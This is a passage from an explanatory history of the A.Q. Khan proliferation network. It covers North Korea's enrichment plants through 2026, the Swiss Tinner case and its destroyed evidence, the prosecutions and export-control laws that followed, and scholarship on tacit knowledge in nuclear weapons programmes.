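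Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running, but he called the claim "not inconsistent" with what he saw, the same cautious phrase the IAEA used for Libya and Iran. From the engineer's answers, he thought the machines were most likely P-2s. He did not believe the dates, arguing in *What I Found in North Korea* (2010) that nobody could have obtained the materials and got so many centrifuges working together in about a year and a half. He thought North Korea had most likely built and run the equipment somewhere else for years before moving it, and that it was highly likely another plant was still hidden.

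Hecker also doubted that North Korea had developed its centrifuges alone. In *Return trip to North Korea* (2010), his slides for a briefing in Washington, he wrote that centrifuges, unlike the country's early reactors, "require help". He listed cooperation with Pakistan since 1993, training at Khan's laboratory, the two dozen centrifuges, and purchases through other countries. He thought the North Koreans had probably made at least some of the components, and he could not rule out cooperation with Iran.

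The visit established that North Korea had a large enrichment plant. It is weaker evidence about Khan, because Hecker took the Pakistani part of the story from Musharraf's memoir and from research by Albright and Brannan rather than from the visit itself. If Khan sent about two dozen centrifuges and North Korea later had 2,000, it must have made or bought almost all of them after his delivery. In that case, the centrifuges he sent would have served mainly as samples, and the drawings and lessons would have been the means of making more.

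### The plants in 2026

North Korea published its first photographs of centrifuges in September 2024, when Kim Jong Un toured a plant, and specialists disagree about what they show. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) identified a more advanced design than the P-2 equivalents that Hecker saw. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, found the machines' appearance consistent with the P-2. Hecker and Robert Carlin, who was with him in 2010, thought the new centrifuges probably offered only a modest improvement. They warned in 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea's Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) that nobody outside North Korea has confirmed the design of any of its centrifuges. All estimates of output depend on what the engineer told them in 2010, and if he misled them, the estimates could be four times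 too high.

Lewis and Lair also found a clue that does not depend on testimony. The first two centrifuge halls at Yongbyon are the same length as the original halls at Kahuta. That would make sense if North Korea had copied Khan's layout, although satellite images cannot show where a layout came from. They estimated that Yongbyon and Kangson, a site near Pyongyang, held about 12,500 centrifuges in mid-2025. That figure excludes a new building at Yongbyon that they thought could hold 24 to 32 more cascades.

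The IAEA has since concluded that the new building is an enrichment plant. It compared satellite images with state media photographs of Kim's June 2026 visit and estimated that the plant can hold up to 28 cascades, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson had been operating since January. In 2020 Heinonen had argued that Kangson was not an enrichment plant, so even experienced inspectors can misread a site they cannot enter.

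In November 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board that North Korea had extended the original Yongbyon plant again and finished the extension's exterior by late October. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists Kusong as a third suspected enrichment site. A South Korean minister said in 2025 that there were four plants, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Kim said in June that the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years, but nobody outside the country can check this claim. In April Grossi estimated the arsenal at "a few dozen warheads", Euronews (2026) reported.

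### Whether North Korea received a weapon design

No public evidence proves that the network gave North Korea a weapon design. The suspicion comes mostly from how Khan treated others. Libya received a design, and an intermediary claiming to speak for Khan offered one to Iraq, so it would be strange if the North Korean customers living at his laboratory had never seen one. Investigators later found weapon designs on computers belonging to the network's middlemen, which shows that copies were available. Khan also wrote that the North Koreans were to help Pakistan fit its nuclear warhead to the Ghauri, the Pakistani version of the Nodong, which they could hardly have done without learning something about the warhead. It is unclear what the "agreed documents" in the 1998 letter were.

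Some of the evidence sounds stronger than it is. In 2004 a senior American official said that Khan had supplied "the complete package", meaning uranium gas and the centrifuges to enrich it, not a bomb. Albright and Brannan think Khan probably also gave North Korea plans for an enrichment plant to produce weapon-grade uranium, but they infer this from the fact that Libya received such plans.

North Korea may not have needed Khan's design. Khan wrote that on a visit in 1999 his hosts took him into a mountain tunnel and showed him the parts of three finished warheads. If that is true, North Korea had a design of its own. Hecker was not convinced that North Korea had enough fissile material for them then, and suggested to Smith and Warrick that Khan was trying to get himself "off the hook" by claiming that his customers already had the bomb. North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium,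 so it is poor evidence of whether the country had a uranium bomb design like the one Libya received.

### Who authorised the sales

Musharraf's memoir gives the official Pakistani position, that Khan was responsible for everything that went to North Korea and that neither the army nor any government was involved or knew. Some evidence supports this. Khan had unusual freedom. He reported directly to the country's leaders, and the military intelligence service had orders to protect his laboratory from foreign spies, not to examine his business. Musharraf also had him questioned in 1999, authorised a raid on a plane bound for North Korea in 2000, and removed him as head of the laboratory in March 2001. A government that had ordered the shipments would have had little reason to search for them. Pakistan also got no obvious benefit from the sales to Libya, and many of the goods never passed through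 the country.

But these events also count against Musharraf, because if he heard reports of centrifuge lessons in 1999 and sent men to search a plane, the army must have known something. The searchers found nothing because somebody had warned Khan's people, so Khan probably had friends in the security services. Earlier leaders had been more indulgent. In 1989 the head of military intelligence told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan that A.Q. Khan was meeting suspicious characters in Dubai, and the president advised the scientist to be careful and stay clear of the agency.

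The case for state involvement is strongest for North Korea because Pakistan wanted something in return. Pakistan needed missiles that could reach most of India, and in April 1998 it tested the Ghauri missile. Even Musharraf's memoir says the plane in the raid was chartered to collect conventional missiles. According to Dawn, Khan told the Associated Press that Musharraf asked him to make his 1999 trip, also to buy missiles, and that a general went with him. The missile trade was therefore state business, and the dispute is over whether the centrifuges were part of it.

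Heinonen thinks nuclear cooperation was probably part of the missile agreement. He writes that the IAEA had information to this effect, citing the memoirs of its former head, ElBaradei, and says a recent history of the Bhutto family confirms it. Lewis and Lair call the deal a barter of P-2 centrifuges for Nodong missiles. Khan described a tacit agreement between the two governments, under which his laboratory would advise on centrifuges and the North Koreans would help with the missile. Yet in his account Pakistan paid $150 million for the missiles and North Korea paid for the centrifuges, which sounds more like two sales than a swap. The two sales could still have been part of one bargain, but the payments weaken the argument that Pakistan had to give up centrifuges because it could not afford missiles.

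In his claims about approval, Khan named senior officers, said three successive army chiefs had allowed the North Koreans to stay, and told the Associated Press that nothing could leave the airport without clearance from military intelligence and the body that manages the nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's embassy in Washington dismissed his written account as baseless. His evidence is limited because the missile work gave the visitors a legitimate reason to be at Kahuta. An army chief could have approved their stay for that purpose without knowing what else they were learning.

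The army very likely knew that North Koreans were living in a laboratory its own soldiers guarded, and by 1999 its chief had at least heard that they were learning about centrifuges. It is plausible that senior officers let the transfers go ahead, more so than for Iran or Libya. There is no proof that a government ordered them, since that claim depends on Khan's word, a disputed letter and the motive offered by the missile trade. Pakistan has better evidence in the records of Khan's interrogation. In July 2008 Dawn reported that the government was considering making details of them public.

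## Seized computers, trials and new laws

Pakistan did not share most of what Khan told his interrogators. Swiss police seized material from three of his suppliers, the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, and Switzerland later burned most of it. The Tinners' computers held bomb designs, which the Swiss government spent more than five years trying to get rid of.

Friedrich Tinner first dealt with Khan in the mid-1970s, when he was export manager of VAT, a Swiss maker of vacuum equipment. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Christoph Blochers Geheimmission in Amerika* (2019) reports that the American embassy complained in March 1979 about Swiss companies helping Pakistan's nuclear programme, but the Swiss authorities kept approving disputed exports. Tinner left VAT after the Americans told its head about his contacts with Khan, and in 1982 he set up his own firm nearby. Khan visited the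 family at home and invited Tinner and his wife to his daughter's wedding.

In 2004 the IAEA gave Switzerland a list of two companies and 15 people it suspected of nuclear trade with Iran and Libya, according to Swissinfo's *Tinner assistant acquitted in nuclear smuggling case*. Federal prosecutors opened a case against the two brothers on 13 October, according to the judgment of the Bundesstrafgericht (federal criminal court), *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012). German police arrested Urs that month, and Germany extradited him the following May.

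### The designs on the computers

*Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the computer files were encrypted and totaled more than 1,000 megabytes, which some newspapers misreported as gigabytes. A later account, *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* (Albright and Rietz), reports that the government destroyed about 500 gigabytes of nuclear information, in some 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the first covered only part of the material. Neither is a good measure of the danger, because the bomb designs in one set of copies filled only 103 pages, or 58 without the duplicates.

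Albright wrote that the files included designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the Chinese one that Libya had handed over. Pakistan had started from the Chinese design and then developed lighter warheads, so Albright suspected that Khan had passed Pakistan's secrets to foreign smugglers. He thought the designs would have suited Iran and North Korea, which both needed a warhead small enough for their missiles. Crail, in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, also described the design as advanced and probably Pakistani. Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that no foreigner had access to its nuclear designs. Albright wrote that Pakistani officials were privately shocked when someone from the IAEA told them about the files, because they realised the designs had to be theirs.

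The Swiss justice ministry warned in July 2009 that anyone who got hold of the pages could build nuclear weapons and endanger millions of lives. The same month, an IAEA expert who had examined the pages told a Swiss parliamentarian that they lacked some of the knowledge needed to build a weapon. The expert is more credible, since the ministry was defending a decision to destroy the pages.

### The order to destroy the evidence

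The Swiss government had no specialists in bomb design and asked the IAEA for help in 2006. Albright reports that the agency advised it to contact the United States or the five recognised nuclear powers, and that the Americans began asking for the files that spring. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, found in *Fall Tinner* (2009) that the justice ministry first learned of the designs in July 2006, when the US attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, told the justice minister, Christoph Blocher, about them in Washington. Both accounts can be right if the first American requests went to the police or the prosecutors, who already had the files.

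Gonzales wanted Switzerland to drop the case and hand over the evidence, the Neue Zürcher Zeitung reports. The Tinners had worked for the CIA, and he feared they would reveal secrets in court. Blocher proposed instead that Switzerland destroy the files itself under IAEA supervision. This would eliminate the dangerous papers and probably cause the prosecution to collapse without anyone ordering it to stop. In August 2007 the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, called the Swiss foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey, and warned that a public trial would undermine the effort to break up the network and harm relations between the two countries. Calmy-Rey later said that she only vaguely remembered the call and had relied more on a report from her own department.

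On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, used emergency powers to order the destruction of everything the police had seized. It never discussed a milder American suggestion to give the bomb designs to a nuclear-armed state that could lawfully hold them and would let Swiss prosecutors consult them.

The oversight committee called the order disproportionate. It found that the cabinet had waited 16 months after the ministry learned of the designs before considering what risk they posed, and that by then there was no specific threat. The government could also have guarded the designs better. The committee blamed the destruction of the remaining evidence on a failure to separate the dangerous papers in time. Yet IAEA experts had done an initial sort in December 2007, and the burning did not begin until late February. Over three days, vans took shredded paper, smashed computers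 and hard drives to a waste incinerator in Bern, where the CIA's station chief in Geneva watched them burn.

The public learned of the files' destruction in May 2008, when President Pascal Couchepin announced that the government had acted to keep them from terrorists. A diplomat familiar with the case told Crail that a country able to safeguard billions in numbered bank accounts could "guard a few CDs", and suspected that the real purpose was to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. Senator Dick Marty thought the cabinet had probably given in to American pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Cabinet comes under fire over nuclear documents*. Khan claimed that the burnt papers would have gone "a long way" towards proving his innocence, but nobody could now check that claim against the originals.

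Protecting the CIA's operation explains the breadth of the order much better than the security argument does. A country without nuclear weapons has good reason not to keep bomb designs, so the security argument was not just a pretext, but it cannot explain burning the family's business records too.

### Thirty-nine forgotten folders

On 16 December 2008, ten months after the fire, a prosecutor came across 39 folders in his own office's archive. They held copies of documents seized from the Tinners, including bomb designs. *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the joint annual report of the oversight committee and its sister committees, explains that the police had made the prosecutors a spare set in 2006 to save them the copying, and that someone had put it in the archive because there was no room elsewhere. The officials who gathered the files for destruction missed this set, as well as papers that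 had reached the courts through the Tinners' appeals.

The Swiss cabinet first hoped that the IAEA would take the sensitive pages and keep them available for the trial, but the agency declined. In June 2009 it told the Swiss that possessing documents about nuclear weapons was in principle incompatible with the obligations of a state that had renounced such weapons, but that the purpose mattered, which in this case was a prosecution. It advised them to restrict access to people who had to see the documents, and said that destroying the documents after the trial would be the safest course.

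Two weeks later the cabinet decided to destroy the bomb designs at once and replace them with descriptions. The federal criminal court objected that the descriptions might not be enough for a fair trial. On 9 July the investigating magistrate, Andreas Müller, went to the federal police with a search warrant and armed officers from the canton of Bern, but other armed officers blocked his way. The key to the storeroom was in a safe, and at one point a senior federal policeman sat on the safe. The cabinet eventually agreed to wait. Müller saw most of the papers but could not copy them, and he never saw folder 10, which concerned the Tinners' work for the CIA.

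The government burned the copies in March 2013, after the verdicts were final. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that IAEA representatives supervised and that the agency kept a few of the papers on uranium enrichment at its request. For this second destruction, the government waited until the investigation was over, as the agency had recommended.

### The plea bargain

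The prosecution continued despite the loss of the evidence, which Blocher had expected to stop it. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial in September 2012, write that enough material resurfaced for prosecutors to rebuild a strong case. The two were not neutral observers, because Albright's institute had earlier helped the prosecutors. The Tinners admitted that from the late 1990s until June 2003 they had knowingly helped Libya's nuclear weapons programme by supplying the network with goods and expertise. The court convicted them of promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons, an offence under the Swiss law on war material.

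None of the three had to go back to prison. The bargain counted their help to the CIA in their favour, but the judges thought the family had cooperated mainly for money and out of fear. They also thought the penalties were too low, especially for the father, but accepted the bargain because a full trial might have collapsed over the missing evidence. The presiding judge, Walter Wüthrich, criticised both the destruction of evidence and the Americans' failure to provide legal assistance.

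The judges had evidence that the Tinners received 25.6 million Swiss francs, including 22.5 million from Tahir, the network's businessman in Dubai. They could not establish how much was left because most of the accounting records had been incinerated.

### Who else had the designs

The IAEA warned in September 2008 that much of the network's information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. The agency did not say how many copies existed or who held them.

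Albright had gone further three months earlier, quoting an unnamed senior IAEA official who doubted that the Tinners were the only people with the designs and called the alternative "a very scary possibility". The official thought others were bound to have received the digital files. Crail reported that investigators had found the advanced design on the network's computers in Bangkok and several other cities, but he did not identify his source.

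Some parts of the story are therefore firmer than others:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The Tinners' files included documents on building nuclear weapons | The IAEA's experts, the Swiss government and the parliamentary committee |
| The network held weapon design information in electronic form | The IAEA |
| A design was more advanced than Libya's and probably Pakistani | Albright in detail, and Crail, partly relying on him |
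| Pakistani officials privately recognised the designs as their own | Albright alone |
| The Tinners hid the designs from the CIA | Albright alone |
| The Tinners may have kept further copies | Albright, and Albright and Rietz, as a suspicion |

Even if the Tinners hid the designs, the CIA may have had a copy. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung, drawing on the book by Collins and Frantz, reports that a CIA team broke into Marco Tinner's house in June 2003 and copied everything on his computers, including the weapon plans. If so, the United States had held a copy for more than four years when the Swiss cabinet ordered Switzerland's copy destroyed. Albright and Rietz write that Switzerland had also shared evidence with other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA, none of whom had to obey the cabinet's order.

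Burning a set of files prevents anyone from stealing that set, but does not show whether other copies exist. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the Tinners' drives may not have shown how often the designs had been copied before the police arrived. A search that finds no further copies may have missed them. The Swiss cabinet could not find every copy in its own government's buildings, although it had a list of the offices involved and officials who were trying to obey. Copies held by smugglers would be much harder to find, because smugglers have a reason to hide them.

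The first fire may even have made other copies harder to trace. The computers held the family's correspondence with Khan, and letters and payment records can show who sent a file to whom. Investigators had worked on the material for more than three years by then and may have extracted the most useful leads, but they could no longer return to the originals when a new suspect or another computer turned up.

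### Prosecutions in other countries

When South African police raided the Tradefin factory near Johannesburg in September 2004, they seized equipment for Libya's enrichment plant, five trunks of photographs, designs and manuals, and a videotape of the inside of Khan's laboratory, the Los Angeles Times reported. The engineer Gerhard Wisser told police that he had urged the factory's owner, Johan Meyer, to melt down the equipment and put the drawings on "an Easter bonfire". Meyer's lawyer said Meyer had refused because he thought the plant was a work of art.

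Meyer avoided prosecution by agreeing to testify against Wisser and Wisser's employee Daniel Geiges. Swiss police arrested another of Wisser's associates, the German engineer Gotthard Lerch, on a German warrant that accused him of taking $4.25 million to help Libya. The outcomes below for Germany, South Africa, Malaysia and Pakistan come from Albright and Rietz, except for Meyer's deal, which the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The Tinners' sentences come from Swissinfo. Albright and Rietz list Marco Tinner's sentence as 2.4 years, probably a slip for 3.4, which would match Swissinfo's 41 months.

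| Person | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months, which he had already spent in custody |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months, with no return to prison |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Two years, suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years, of which he served about two |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Terms of up to 18 years, replaced by five years of conditional imprisonment, mostly house arrest |
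| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Charges dropped in return for evidence |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | Never charged, but held for four years under a security law |
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardoned, then several years of house arrest |

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key people, so most of them never faced a court. Those who escaped prosecution included half a dozen of Khan's closest associates, the managers of the Malaysian factory and many subcontractors. A Turkish case was still open in 2012, but few people expected it to lead to a trial. Albright and Rietz nevertheless thought the Swiss verdict would deter others. The outcomes in the table suggest a weaker deterrent, since two of the three men who spent longest in prison were brothers who had helped the CIA, and Khan never stood trial for his sales.

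### Why knowledge was hard to prosecute

The people who trained the Libyans were among those who never faced charges. A prosecutor can use shipping papers and the goods themselves to prove an illegal export of goods. Training leaves no such evidence, and a trainer can say that welding or quality control has many uses.

Intent was also hard to prove in cases involving hardware. Wisser and Geiges said they had thought the South African equipment was for a water purification plant. A magistrate found that this lacked "the ring of truth", given Wisser's experience in the nuclear industry. But an engineer who had designed a centrifuge control system for the Tinners maintained that it was for civilian use, and the Swiss federal criminal court acquitted him in December 2014. Because enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, such a defence is hard to disprove without evidence of what the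 accused knew about the customer.

The Tinner files exposed a different gap, because Swiss law required a licence to send centrifuge drawings abroad but had no rules on keeping them at home. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that renounce nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA confirmed that Switzerland could lawfully possess enrichment documents. The oversight committee pointed out the absurdity of the cabinet refusing to give a magistrate papers that any private citizen in Switzerland was free to own.

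The law was stricter about bomb designs than about centrifuge drawings, which have a peaceful use. A state without nuclear weapons could not keep bomb designs indefinitely, but centrifuge drawings were legal. The drawings are nevertheless more useful to a bomb maker, because producing the uranium is the hardest part of making a bomb. A smuggler could collect a full set of them in Switzerland without breaking the law until he sent them abroad. The Tinners were finally convicted of an offence that covered expertise as well as goods, but it applied only because they admitted knowing what Libya wanted.

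### Resolution 1540 and Pakistan's export law

The UN Security Council responded to gaps like these by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour. Earlier treaties had mainly bound governments in their own dealings. The resolution obliges every state to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or trafficking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control its exports of related materials. It defines these materials to include technology usable to design or produce such weapons, so it covers drawings as well as machine parts.

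States decide how to write and enforce the laws. A committee of the Council's members reviews the states' reports and helps arrange assistance. Its current mandate runs until November 2032. It has no inspectors and cannot punish a state that passes laws but does not enforce them.

The resolution also defines a non-state actor as someone who acts without the lawful authority of any state. Khan fits that definition if he sold centrifuges without his government's knowledge, as Musharraf maintained. He fits it much less well if the army approved the sales to North Korea. The duty to control exports would still apply, but the officials responsible for enforcing it would be the ones who had let the centrifuges leave the country.

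Pakistan passed its own export control act in September 2004. The act covers goods, technologies, material and equipment related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems. It applies to Pakistani citizens at home and abroad, and offenders face up to 14 years in prison. It would have given prosecutors a clear charge against someone who sold drawings in Dubai, as Khan's associates did in 1987. But Musharraf had pardoned Khan seven months before the act passed, so it was never used against him.

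The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, distinguish technical data from technical assistance, and most controls on intangible transfer follow this distinction. Technical data is written or recorded information, such as blueprints and manuals, and is mostly explicit knowledge. Technical assistance includes training, skills and advice, and is the usual way to pass on tacit knowledge. The guidelines exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public, since governments could not control either without licensing ordinary science. Members apply the guidelines through their own laws, and Pakistan has never been a member.

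### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In *Intangible Threats*, an essay for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Montiel (2025) argues that these controls are failing. The main difficulty, he writes, is that a recipient has to obtain a piece of knowledge only once and can then keep it, use it and pass it on. His examples include aeronautics software that reached a Beijing university with military ties, aerospace data that an American company sent to a subsidiary in China, and a professor whom Norway expelled over research that might have helped China build hypersonic missiles.

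These cases come mostly from missile and aircraft technology, so they are indirect evidence about nuclear controls. They all came to light, so they are also evidence that enforcement sometimes works, if late. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, because they don't include the transfers that no authority noticed. Controls on goods have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Montiel mentions a 2025 Chinese delivery to Iran of a chemical used in missile fuel, which outsiders could at least detect and weigh.

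He proposes that experts obtain a licence before sharing sensitive knowledge abroad, and that laboratories install software to stop controlled documents from leaving their networks. Such software might catch an employee who emails drawings, but it would not stop one who describes them in conversation or photographs a screen. The licences would depend on experts declaring what they planned to share, and on employers noticing when they did not.

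## Studies of how much a design helps its buyer

Laws against exporting blueprints are based on the assumption that a blueprint greatly helps whoever receives it. Since the 1990s, sociologists, political scientists and engineers have tested that assumption by studying what happened when one weapons programme tried to use another's knowledge. Most of them think a design helps less than its buyer expects, but they disagree about how much less, and about whether Khan's customers would have done any worse without him.

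### Copying the Nagasaki bomb

In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, published the study that later writers on the subject usually start from. A version of it is a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They asked whether explicit knowledge is enough to build a nuclear weapon or whether the builders also need tacit knowledge. Their example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain. If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with fissile material and a detailed design could build a bomb without much trouble.

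The physicists who planned the first American bomb expected their task to be fairly easy. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Eugene Wigner thought a bomb would be easy to put together once somebody had produced the fissile material, so he advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory. By 1945 Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff. The physicists had understood the basic idea by early 1943, and much of the later work was engineering that they had underestimated.

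The Soviet Union tried to repeat this work from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, supplied a detailed description of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, received it in the second half of 1945 and decided that copying it was safer than finishing his own design. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. The Soviet Union tested its copy in 1949, four years after he got the papers, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

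Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. He had some reason to play down its value, since doing so left more of the credit to his own scientists. The information clearly saved the Soviet team some effort, because they knew which approach had worked and did not have to pursue as many at once.

Besides information, Britain had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they helped write a working manual from memory. Britain set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, but took five years and changed the design twice. In 1944 its planners had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The former Los Alamos scientists knew what the finished bomb should be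 like, but none of them had worked on every part of it, and they often didn't know how to make the parts. A buyer who hires a few experts may run into the same difficulty, because a large project's skills are spread across the whole organisation.

Pakistan's experience is closest to that of Khan's customers, since it worked from the Chinese design that Libya later received. Pakistan still took several years to master the bomb. An American official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, China reportedly also gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. That report comes from Khan's own written accounts, but if it is true, Pakistan had both the design and the fissile material and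 still could not build a bomb quickly.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Nearly all these programmes had to produce their own fissile material, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Every foreign programme also seems to have succeeded at its first test, which is surprising if the crucial skills are so hard to acquire. The only newcomer that failed was the American laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952. It could read everything Los Alamos had written, but its first two devices fizzled, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of design, so its failures are stronger evidence that new designs are risky than that documents are insufficient.

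### Whether the bomb could be forgotten

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and decades of test results, but still depended on judgement. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's force was within 25 per cent of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and one interviewee thought the country had about 50 good designers. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design and found that he couldn't.

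Some of the designers interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to say computers could not replace experience. The two sociologists reply that the few who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge either. That is a fair answer, but the interviews have another problem. Most of the designers had worked on compact, highly refined weapons that leave little room for error, and a country that wanted one basic bomb could manage with less judgement.

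Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought advanced machinery from Western companies, obtained relevant computer programs and searched the scientific literature thoroughly. It still had no bomb after about 15 years, and the study attributes much of the delay to a shortage of skilled people. This was not the only cause, since Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

If the skills needed to build a bomb exist only in people, they can disappear when those people die. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article based on their research, the two sociologists argue that nuclear weapons can therefore be "uninvented". In their view, if nobody designed or made a bomb for perhaps two generations, the physics and the blueprints would survive, but anyone who wanted a weapon would have to repeat much of the original learning. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*,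 Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

The longer study claims only that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. Later generations would still know that a bomb is possible, and that knowledge helped earlier programmes. Britain's first test encouraged France, and China's showed other developing countries that a state did not have to be highly industrialised to build a bomb. Engineers could still learn some of the relevant skills in nuclear power stations or conventional arms factories. The study also cannot rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon, because nobody is known to have tried one.

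An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that the weapon design itself is less valuable than it seems. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They did so on paper and never had to build the device, so the result is consistent with the tacit knowledge argument. But if three capable physicists could work out a design from public sources, then the design Khan sold to Libya contained less that was unavailable elsewhere. Its main advantage was that China had already tested it.

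### Absorption and politics

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme but does not stop it, because a determined state can eventually acquire the skills. Until then, the programme will probably fail more often and spend more. He thinks governments should value the delay because it gives them time for diplomacy and economic pressure.

Dennis illustrates the problem with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented at Berkeley. The Berkeley group published many papers about it, but outsiders often could not build one without help from somebody who had worked there. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he recruited a Berkeley graduate to make sure it got built. Iran did much the same when it brought in a foreign weapons specialist in the 1990s, which Dennis reads as an attempt to buy tacit knowledge.

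Some tacit knowledge is eventually built into machines. Dennis points out that a standard method for copying DNA once worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy equipment that does it. A design can therefore become more useful as ordinary industry improves. A study of what buyers could do with a blueprint in 1990 may underestimate what they could do with the same blueprint today.

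The political scientist Alexander Montgomery puts more weight on the buyer. His 2005 article on dismantling nuclear supply networks, *Ringing in Proliferation*, discussed the limits set by tacit knowledge. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he distinguishes between acquiring a technology, putting it into production and fitting it into an existing programme. Selling drawings achieves only the first. To get further, a buyer needs what he calls absorption capacity, which includes money, a mature organisation and the ability to concentrate on a problem and experiment. It also needs local industry, because a design may depend on materials and skills that its original owners could find nearby.

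As a result, the states that most want foreign help are often the least able to use it. Khan said much the same about Iran and Libya, claiming they lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". His opinion was informed, but he had a motive to portray his customers as incapable, because it made what he had done seem less harmful.

Political interference can ruin a programme even when its engineers are good. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that rulers who run the state as their personal property tend to interfere with their scientists and destroy the professional habits that a long, difficult project requires. Montgomery draws on this and related research to conclude that personal dictatorships seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments and to succeed less often. Libya, which kept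 reorganising the bodies in charge of its programme, fits this pattern well, but North Korea is an extremely personal dictatorship that has both the bomb and several thousand centrifuges.

### Suppliers who trade among themselves

In *Proliferation Rings*, published the year Khan confessed, Braun and Chyba (2004) were much more pessimistic. They worried about trade among developing countries that had each mastered something the others lacked. Pakistan could enrich uranium and North Korea could build missiles, so each could save years of work by trading with the other. As more countries joined, such a ring could develop its own factories and stop depending on Western companies. Export controls in the older industrial countries would then be irrelevant, and outsiders would have less time to react because each programme would advance faster.

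Braun and Chyba's argument also counters much of the literature on tacit knowledge, because a buyer doesn't need every skill if its partners have the missing ones. Partners can teach, make repairs and keep delivering, none of which comes with a stolen blueprint. The Khan network offered Libya a nearly complete enrichment plant and continuing help to run it. Braun and Chyba write that in 1990 one could still argue that suppliers in the developing world had little to offer and were mostly cautious about selling it, but by 2004 neither claim was true.

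Matthew Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* gives their argument some wider support. It counts at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002 and argues that such help speeds up the spread of weapons. Montgomery accepts the count but thinks the buyers got limited results.

Dennis doubts that Libya could have used the complete plant. He asks who in the country could have operated it, and points out that Libya had bought sophisticated Western arms that nobody in its forces could use. He adds that Khan would have "held hostage"
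 Libya for every skill its own people lacked. This objection is serious when a country buys a whole plant from one seller, but weaker when two governments have a long partnership and each needs something from the other, as Pakistan and North Korea did.

Later evidence has weakened parts of the 2004 article, which relied heavily on press reports and early estimates. The article repeats an estimate that Iran could assemble 500 working centrifuges by 1995, several years before Iran's first successful test. That estimate equated having the parts with being able to use them, as American analysts had done with Libya. The network also depended on European engineers until the end, so it never became independent of richer countries. Braun and Chyba acknowledge that controls could still work. Authorities stopped a shipment in Egypt that contained tubes for about 4,000 North Korean centrifuges, although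 North Korea had made considerable progress by then.

### Whether the customers needed Khan

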